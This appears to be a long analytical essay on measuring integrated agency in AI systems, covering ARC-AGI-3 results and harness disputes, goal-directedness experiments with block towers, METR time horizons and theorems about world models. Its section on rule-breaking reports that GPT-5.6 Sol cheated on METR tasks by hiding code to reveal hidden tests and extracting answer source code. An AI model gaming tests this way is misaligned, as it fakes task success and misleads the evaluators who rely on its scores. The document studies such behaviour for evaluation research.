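|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
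| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter and far from Astra's score with the standard harness. The other later scores may therefore also come from Provider Adapter runs, so comparing them directly with the July scores would be a mistake.

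Not every recent model does well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The ability to solve the puzzles is evidently not enough to do well at the games.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Between March and July, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game. Coding models then compared these strategies with 160 replays and the accompanying reasoning, and a person checked the findings.

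The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the cd82 environment, Opus had discovered by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never formed a plan to turn the container correctly and then dip it to reproduce the target pattern.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, as one would expect if they were relying on memorised patterns. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks, and wasted actions on that assumption.

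In other cases a model won a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. The belief was wrong, but acting on it was enough to complete the level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. A tester who saw only the first level would have credited Opus with a world model it did not have.

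The two models scored similarly but failed in different ways. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others but never committed to it. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because ARC Prize staff did not have its reasoning from the scored run and had to use a separate run with different settings. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its actions. The ka59 case is more convincing because Opus's behaviour on the second level fits the mistaken belief it had expressed.

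### Astra's notes and action counts

GPT-6 Astra did much better at keeping track of a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the shorthand the model invented for its notes. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, load and direction. Another note gave a plan to extend one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first, and others gave the screen coordinates of each control. In July, Claude Opus 5 had similarly put tasks into algebraic notation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

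Such notes are good evidence that Astra keeps a record of the situation, especially with the standard harness, which discards the model's private reasoning after every action. Any information from turn 3 that Astra used on turn 50 must have come from the visible history, which includes those notes.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. This is unusually direct evidence of prediction and error correction, but it is evidence about Astra combined with coding tools, which the human testers did not have.

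With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had worked out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

The low action counts rule out blind search, which would need thousands of actions, but not prior knowledge, because a player who already knows the rules also needs few. The Foundation's human data could help separate exploration from prior knowledge, since it includes an estimate of the fewest actions a player with full knowledge would need on each level. Suppose that minimum is 8 on one level and a typical new player needs 20. A system that takes 11 may have explored well. A system that matches the minimum whenever a level introduces a new rule probably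 knew the rules beforehand, as the replay program in effect does. A single average over all levels hides this difference, because even a new player has little to explore on a level that introduces nothing new.

Action counts also leave out thinking. A system can consider thousands of moves in its private reasoning before making one, and only the move it makes is counted. Astra needed little experience of the games, but its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

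### Which system was tested

The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI tried to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only its past moves and brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

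OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI argues that the original score understated the model's ability, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and keeps that reasoning available in its products.

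ARC Prize has good reasons for wanting a common, minimal interface. If every company uses its own harness, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better harness. The standard harness gives each model everything it needs to solve the games and lets it decide what to write down. Choosing what to remember is part of acting well over time, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

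The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, took a position between these two. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the settings and costs are public, though he admitted that this could make comparisons between companies less even. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both kinds of result, with separate labels.

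Astra's two scores, together with OpenAI's results for Sol, make it possible to look at the model and the memory separately:

| Model and games | Discards private reasoning | Keeps reasoning and uses compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Better memory raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 37. But Sol with better memory still scored lower than Astra without it, so memory alone does not explain Astra's result. The two rows come from different games, so the comparison between models is only approximate. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people often made a worse comparison, between Astra's 99.9% with better memory and Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The like-for-like scores on the semi-private games are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

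It is less clear which memory feature matters most. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If that setting removes private reasoning, there was none to keep, so the difference must come from compaction or something else about how the history reached the model. With the standard harness, Astra scored lower at the "low" setting (17.5%) than at "none". This may be because, without private reasoning, it wrote more of its working into its replies, which the harness carries forward. Each score comes from a single run, so smaller differences, such as between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

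Memory in the harness counts toward a system's record of the situation, just as a file of notes does. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward from one step to the next only what has been recorded, so a failure may reflect an inadequate record rather than poor planning. If a company always deploys the model with a better memory, the model with that memory is the system its customers will use.

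A tester can apply Chollet's distinction by asking where the information about a particular game came from. The harness with the Provider Adapter preserves what the model has found out by playing, while people supplied every move in the replay program. Harnesses that contain hints or strategies fall between these, and the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit for their success. Astra's 99.9% is therefore fair evidence about Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and its 62.7% about Astra with only its own notes. Anyone who claims integrated agency should specify which of these systems they mean.

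### Whether training on similar games explains the rise

Developers could also have trained models on generated games that resemble the benchmark's, as the Foundation suspects happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. A model would then be familiar with the kind of game even though the private games themselves were new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and acknowledges that it could raise scores without improving anything else.

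The timing fits this explanation. Companies have had public examples since the 2025 preview, and scores rose from below 1% to above 95% within about six months of the launch. The games are also convenient for training because a program can check whether a player has won. ARC Prize's account of Astra's result includes no information about Astra's training data, so it cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

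ARC Prize's check is of limited use here. It compares public with semi-private scores over time, on the theory that public games are easier to overfit and that a change in the gap can reveal a leak. But training on generated games could raise both scores together. The expected gap is also unclear, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as harder than the public ones, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper.

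Such training may not explain everything. It cannot account for the gap between Astra's two scores, because the same trained model produced both. Leading models have also done well at some games outside the benchmark. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is modest evidence, because the game is a sequel and the model played it through OpenAI's coding software.

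Training on many invented games might also teach a model to explore, form theories and plan, much as a person who plays many puzzle games gets better at new ones. This would be a real skill, but the test would then support a claim only about small grid games with simple controls, not about unfamiliar environments in general.

So similar training data could explain part of the rise, but the scores alone don't show how much. A tester could learn more by building games with a different format, such as hidden information or rules that change halfway, and calibrating them on people as before. If human scores stayed level while Astra's fell sharply, familiarity with the format would be the likely explanation. If Astra still matched people, that explanation would be much weaker.

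ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it said from the start that a perfect score on the benchmark would not prove that a system has it. It describes the benchmark as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. For example, a key that opens a gate in ARC-AGI-3 will always open it in the same situation, and every level can be won. A delivery robot, however, has to deal with gates that sometimes stick and customers who are not at home.

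## Testing whether abilities work together over a long task

A delivery robot can pass a separate test of each ability it needs and still deliver badly. Suppose it reads each house number three times when its only job is to find a door, and is almost always right. On a real delivery, when it also has to plan a route, avoid traffic and keep to a schedule, it reads each number only once and leaves the parcel at 68 instead of 86. The robot can read house numbers, but it does not make full use of that ability when the delivery depends on it.

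A low score on the whole task doesn't prove that the system combines its abilities poorly either, because small failure rates on the parts add up. As in tests with a changed rule, the tester should compare the system's success rate with the rate its separately measured abilities predict.

### Goal-directedness relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure on this kind of comparison. They define goal-directedness as a system's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

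goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower. Suppose random play produces a 13 cm tower on average, full use of the system's abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, and the system builds a 16 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 13) / (17 − 13) = 0.75.

A system with weaker abilities can score higher. If another system could build a tower of at most 15 cm, and does so, it scores 1 even though its tower is shorter. A negative score means the system did worse than random play, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated its abilities.

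### The block-building experiment

The hard part is finding out how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that can be split into smaller ones, and tested each model on those separately. The models worked with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and gave one command at a time.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
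|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Read the heights and divide the blocks into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
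| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build | All five |

Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the models had been told that they could repeat them. If two blocks are 9 and 9.5 cm high, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about 35% of the time. Averaging ten measurements of each reduces that to about 11%.

In Plan and Execute, each action also had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A model therefore had to detect when a block was not where it had tried to put it, and to ignore the irrelevant text.

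Everitt and colleagues then simulated a version of each model that used its abilities fully. For Information Gathering, the simulation worked like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from those the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Stack the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of the tower.
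4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the average.

The baseline was the result of stacking two blocks at random. For the other tasks, the simulation also included how many arrangements the model could generate, how accurately it calculated their heights, and how often it chose or built the wrong one.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks.

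### Less careful measurement inside a larger task

No model was fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The most informative result was that every model measured a block fewer times when the measurement was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them and built a worse tower than it could have.

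Everitt and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation made the three Gemini models worse at measuring by leading them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so they still had the ability late in a conversation but did not fully use it without being asked. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, since longer conversations lowered its performance in some cases.

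The results for execution were different. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation, so both scored high on goal-directedness. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, so a tester who had only the separate scores would have expected them to do best on the larger task, but they did no better than the others.

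The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well short of what full use of its abilities would have achieved. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The calculation assumes that the models understood how the parts fit together. The logs show that they nearly always did, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also left out runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This mostly affected the smaller models and may have hidden some of their worst failures.

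A low score is also ambiguous because a model may have goals besides the one in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring to save time could be combining its abilities well to balance the stated goal against speed. The low score would correctly indicate weak pursuit of the stated goal, but it would not be evidence that the model fails to combine its abilities.

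These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but had to drop them because they kept inventing the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) took a similar approach, testing an agent's abilities before changing its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps toward another goal. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled a goal did affect its behaviour.

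*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related problem, in which participants choose which goals to learn to achieve. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept exploiting one solution or performed poorly. Settling for an early solution resembles settling for one measurement, but the experiment did not compare the models' performance with their separately tested abilities, so it is only indirect evidence that the models combine their abilities poorly.

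### Why a response table could score 1

The formula depends only on behaviour in the full task and the subtasks. So if a system uses its abilities fully and scores 1, a response table with the same policy also scores 1.

Nobody could build that table for a long task with noisy measurements, but a short script might do almost as well on Information Gathering. It would measure every block ten times, average the results and stack the two blocks with the highest averages. If it also measured ten times in the subtask, its performance would not drop in the larger task, and it would score about 1. The script would keep a record of the heights, but the engineer who wrote it would have connected measurement to the goal.

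The measure is therefore good at detecting when a system combines its abilities poorly, but a high score could still come from stored answers or routines. To check for these, a tester can change the goal, for example by asking for the two blocks whose combined height is closest to 14 cm. A script written to build the tallest tower would still build it, whereas a system that combines its abilities should measure just as carefully and then choose different blocks.

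### Whether the score depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their example is a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat now or claim the cheese for later. These are slightly different goals, and the mouse's behaviour may fit several of them. On their view, a measurement describes the relation between a system and the framework an observer uses to model it.

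They also object to the usual framework, in which one agent acts in an environment governed by chance. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do and what the other expects it to do. The calculations soon become too large to carry out.

The choice of goal affects the block-building scores. Suppose careful play produces a 17 cm tower after 40 measurements, while a model builds a 16 cm tower after four. If height is all that matters, careful play is better. If each measurement takes 0.05 cm off the score, careful play scores 17 − 2 = 15 and the model scores 16 − 0.2 = 15.8, so measuring only four times looks like good judgement rather than lack of effort.

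The best reply is that a quantity can depend on a choice and still be objective once that choice is made. The distance to a city depends on the city, but people who pick the same one should measure the same distance. Once a tester has fixed the goal, the subtasks and the random baseline, anyone can repeat the experiment and check the number. Competing descriptions of the goal also lead to different predictions. If the tester replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants only cheese should lose interest, but one that is just hungry should not.

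Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a milder reply, that such measures are useful heuristics, if researchers make their assumptions explicit. They also allow that testing abilities first could deal with some odd cases, such as a stone that "wants" cheese and, because it can't move, does as well as any stone could. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the stone's best return equals its random return, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined.

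Their objection still limits what we can conclude from a score. Some goals would produce the same behaviour in every test that anyone has run. Everitt and colleagues also accept that a model may appear fully goal-directed when a task is broken down one way but not another. A claim should therefore name the goal and the breakdown, and it should not treat the score as evidence of the system's goals in general.

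### Time horizons

A block-building run may take only a dozen steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on much longer software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It normally runs the AI system six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the 80% horizon.

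The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems typically complete tasks several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task requires a system to keep a record of the situation and correct some errors, which a set of short questions does not.

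However, human time is only a rough guide to how much sustained control a task requires. A job may take a person eight hours because they first have to learn an unfamiliar programming library. A model that knows the library from its training can skip that step, so it may complete an eight-hour task with little sustained control. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly affect how quickly they double.

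Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight, according to a list of limitations by one of the method's main developers (METR, January 2026). Poor perception is part of the reason, so a model can have trouble with a long visual task even if it is good at keeping to a plan.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which favours systems trained on problems that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered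 none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that time horizons on real research work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that they grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

### Reading error correction from the curve

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons might seem to show how well a system controls a long task. Suppose a system has the same chance λ of a fatal mistake in every minute. Its probability of completing a task of *t* minutes is then *e*^(−λ*t*), which gives

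50% horizon = ln 2 / λ = 0.693/λ

80% horizon = ln 1.25 / λ = 0.223/λ

If the failure rate λ is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.223/0.693 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, whatever the value of λ. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon.

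A model that became less coherent as a task went on would tend to have a ratio above 0.32, because its success rate would stay high on short tasks and then drop sharply on longer ones. If its failure rate rose in proportion to the time elapsed, for example, the ratio would be √0.32 ≈ 0.57. Opus 4.5's ratio therefore doesn't show that it was bad at correcting its errors.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the low ratio without any change in error correction. Suppose 40% of tasks at every length are hard for the system, and its chance of success on these halves with every 30 minutes of task length. On the other 60%, its chance of success halves with every 20 hours. Overall success is then 80% at 28 minutes and 50% at 316 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, although the failure rate is constant within each kind of task. At 28 minutes the system fails about half the hard tasks, and at 316 minutes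 it fails almost all of them but still completes most of the easy ones.

METR's results suggest that much of GPT-5's apparent unreliability on real tasks comes from consistent differences between tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a separate coin toss, only 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

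The way METR fits the curve is another reason for caution. METR (2026) gave the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

The ratio depends only on β, the steepness of the curve, and a ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a β of about 0.58. Every task affects β, including the longest ones. METR explains in its list of limitations that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The figures for Opus 4.5 also predate a March 2026 correction to how METR estimated β.

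There are few data for the task lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the task set behind METR's 2025 estimates includes only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes, its ratio to the 50% horizon could be anything from 0.02 to 0.25.

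An extra minute of human time does not always make a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. In that range, a small change in a model's overall success rate can therefore change its 80% horizon a lot.

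### Testing recovery directly

Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake on 2% of steps, and any mistake it does not repair ruins the task. If it repairs none of them, it completes about 13% of 100-step tasks (0.98^100). If it repairs 90% of them, only 0.2% of steps contain an unrepaired mistake, and it completes about 82% (0.998^100). A system that makes serious mistakes on only 0.2% of steps and never repairs them would also complete about 82%. The tester has to observe what happens after a mistake to tell these two systems apart.

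Everitt and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind. They asked models to build a tower from 15 blocks and made it collapse when it reached a certain height. A model could then give up or start again. Models that were more goal-directed on the main tasks generally built higher towers, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. The test measures persistence after a setback, which is part of error correction. But the collapse is obvious and the model did not cause it, so the result does not show whether a model can find and repair its own mistakes.

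Persistence can also result from a failure of control. In the height-estimation task, some weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept repeating the same measurement command. Counting measurements would have made these models seem diligent. Everitt and colleagues reported the median number of measurements because a few such runs can greatly increase the mean.

A stronger test would start from one of the system's own errors. The tester stops the run soon after the error and makes two copies of it. One copy continues with the error in place. In the other, the tester repairs both the error and the system's notes about it. Both copies have the same work left, so a difference in success should mostly reflect the effect of the error. If the repaired copies succeed 80% of the time and the unrepaired ones 60%, the system recovers from about 0.6/0.8 = 75% of such errors, assuming a full recovery restores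 the original chance of success.

Copies can also help test coherence over a long run. The tester gives the same small task to a fresh copy of the system and to one that has been working for hours. If the long-running copy does worse, the long history has affected its ability. If it does equally well when asked but stops using the ability in its own work, the problem is more like the one Everitt and colleagues found with measuring. For the delivery robot, the task could be to read a house number at the start of a shift and again after 50 deliveries.

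### When a system breaks the rules

Long tasks give a system more opportunities to get a good score without doing what the tester intended. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

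The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same behaviour by Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of both.

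METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense if the claim is that a model can do the work as instructed. But this may understate what the model can do, since a model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can make the scoring program register a pass. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's horizon. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

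Cheating alone isn't evidence against integrated agency. To steal the answers from a hidden test, a system may have to work out how the test operates, predict what an exploit will reveal and use the result. These are several components of the working definition, directed at a high score instead of the finished program the task required. But a system could also have learned the exploit as a habit, because similar tricks earned rewards in training.

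A tester could test this with a form of outcome devaluation. One group of runs would be scored automatically as usual. In the other, the system would learn at the start that the hidden tests no longer count and that a programmer will judge the code by reading it. A system that cheats because it predicts a better score should then not look for the hidden tests, while one that cheats from habit should still look for them. The wording must otherwise be the same, because METR believes the prompt and the exact task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

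## What success at many goals proves about a system

A system that completes one long task may have learned little beyond that task. Success at many different goals in the same environment is harder to explain that way. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if a system does nearly as well as possible on enough multi-step goals, its policy contains the information needed to predict what each action does. They also proved that a tester can recover that information from the system's choices alone.

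People often cite an older result, Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller must act deterministically. Even a controller that always does the same thing meets that condition.

### Goal depth and failure rate

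The new theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability *P*. For instance, when the delivery robot pushes a sticky gate, the gate might open with *P* = 0.7. The system can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of these probabilities, each with a limited error.

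A simple goal is to take a certain action now, or to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. A tester can put simple goals in sequence and can also offer alternatives, any one of which is enough. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. "Go to the depot, then the flat, then the charger" has a depth of 3.

The failure rate *d* measures how far the system falls short of the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a system with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

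A policy for a single goal does not contain enough information to work out its environment's transition probabilities. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 such probabilities. A single-goal policy that depends only on the current state picks one of five actions in each of the 20 states, which amounts to 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits.

### How a choice reveals a probability

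Suppose a tester wants to know what the robot's policy implies about the gate. The tester offers two ways to succeed. The robot can press a red button and then get the gate to open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then get it to open more than *k* times. The robot can't affect how often the gate opens, so its only real decision is which button to press. If *P* = 0.7, its chances are:

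| *k* | Red: at most *k* openings | Blue: more than *k* openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The tester raises *k* from zero and notes the value at which the robot switches from blue to red. A perfect robot switches at 7, so the estimate of *P* is 7/10 = 0.7. The tester only needs to see which button the robot presses first and doesn't have to watch it push the gate. A switch at 7 is consistent with any *P* from about 0.65 to 0.74, and goals with more pushes narrow the range.

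A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could make some wrong choices. At *k* = 6, red's 35% is more than half of blue's 65%, so pressing red would be within the permitted failure rate. This robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, but not at 5, where red's chance is far less than half of blue's.

Each push adds two simple goals to the sequence, one for reaching the gate and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so ten pushes have a depth of 21. For a policy that never acts at random, Richens and colleagues proved that

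error in the estimate of *P* ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

With *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 at a depth of 51 and √(0.5/200) = 0.05 at a depth of 201. Halving this limit takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also offset a high failure rate. A system that achieves a quarter of the best possible success rate (*d* = 0.75) has an error of at most 0.10 at depth 201, the same limit as a perfect system at depth 51.

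The bound is weak for rare events. If *P* = 0.01, the bound allows an error as large as *P* itself, even for a system that performs perfectly on goals of depth 201. A policy could therefore do very well on these goals while implying that a rare danger never occurs.

### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also considered a system that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve in the next step. Such a system only needs to pick the action most likely to work. If two buttons can open a gate and the system presses the left one, the left button works at least as often as the right. But this choice doesn't reveal how often either button works, since the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01.

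They proved that no procedure can put any limit on an individual probability from choices like these, even if the tester tries every possible one-step goal. Whatever the system chooses, its choices would also be perfect in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and the probabilities in that environment could be anything. A perfect score on one-step goals therefore doesn't prove that a system has a world model, however many goals the test includes.

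### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Their agents explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what they had seen, and planned with it. The researchers trained ten agents for each length of exploration, then used only the agents' choices to estimate the transition probabilities. The average errors were:

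| Steps of exploration | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

In 10,000 steps, an agent can try each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting the results of 100 tries gives an error of about 0.03 on average. Most of the remaining error in the bottom row therefore probably came from the agents' limited experience rather than from the procedure.

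The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked when their average failure rate was low, which is encouraging for using it on real systems. But every agent had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. It doesn't test the claim that any sufficiently capable system must have one, which rests on the proof.

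### Imperfect, random and partly blind systems

The theorem requires the same failure rate to hold for every goal up to the given depth, although its proof uses only some of those goals. This requirement is demanding because small shortfalls can compound over a long sequence of goals, as they do over the steps of a long task. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not already optimal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for it at every depth.

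Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time and claim nothing about the rest of the environment. They ask the system to choose between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1, which locates the probability more precisely. With 50 attempts, a failure rate of 5% and *P* = 0.5, they limit the error to 0.025, compared with 0.073 from the original theorem. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that a system's choices fit a known environment but can't map an unknown one.

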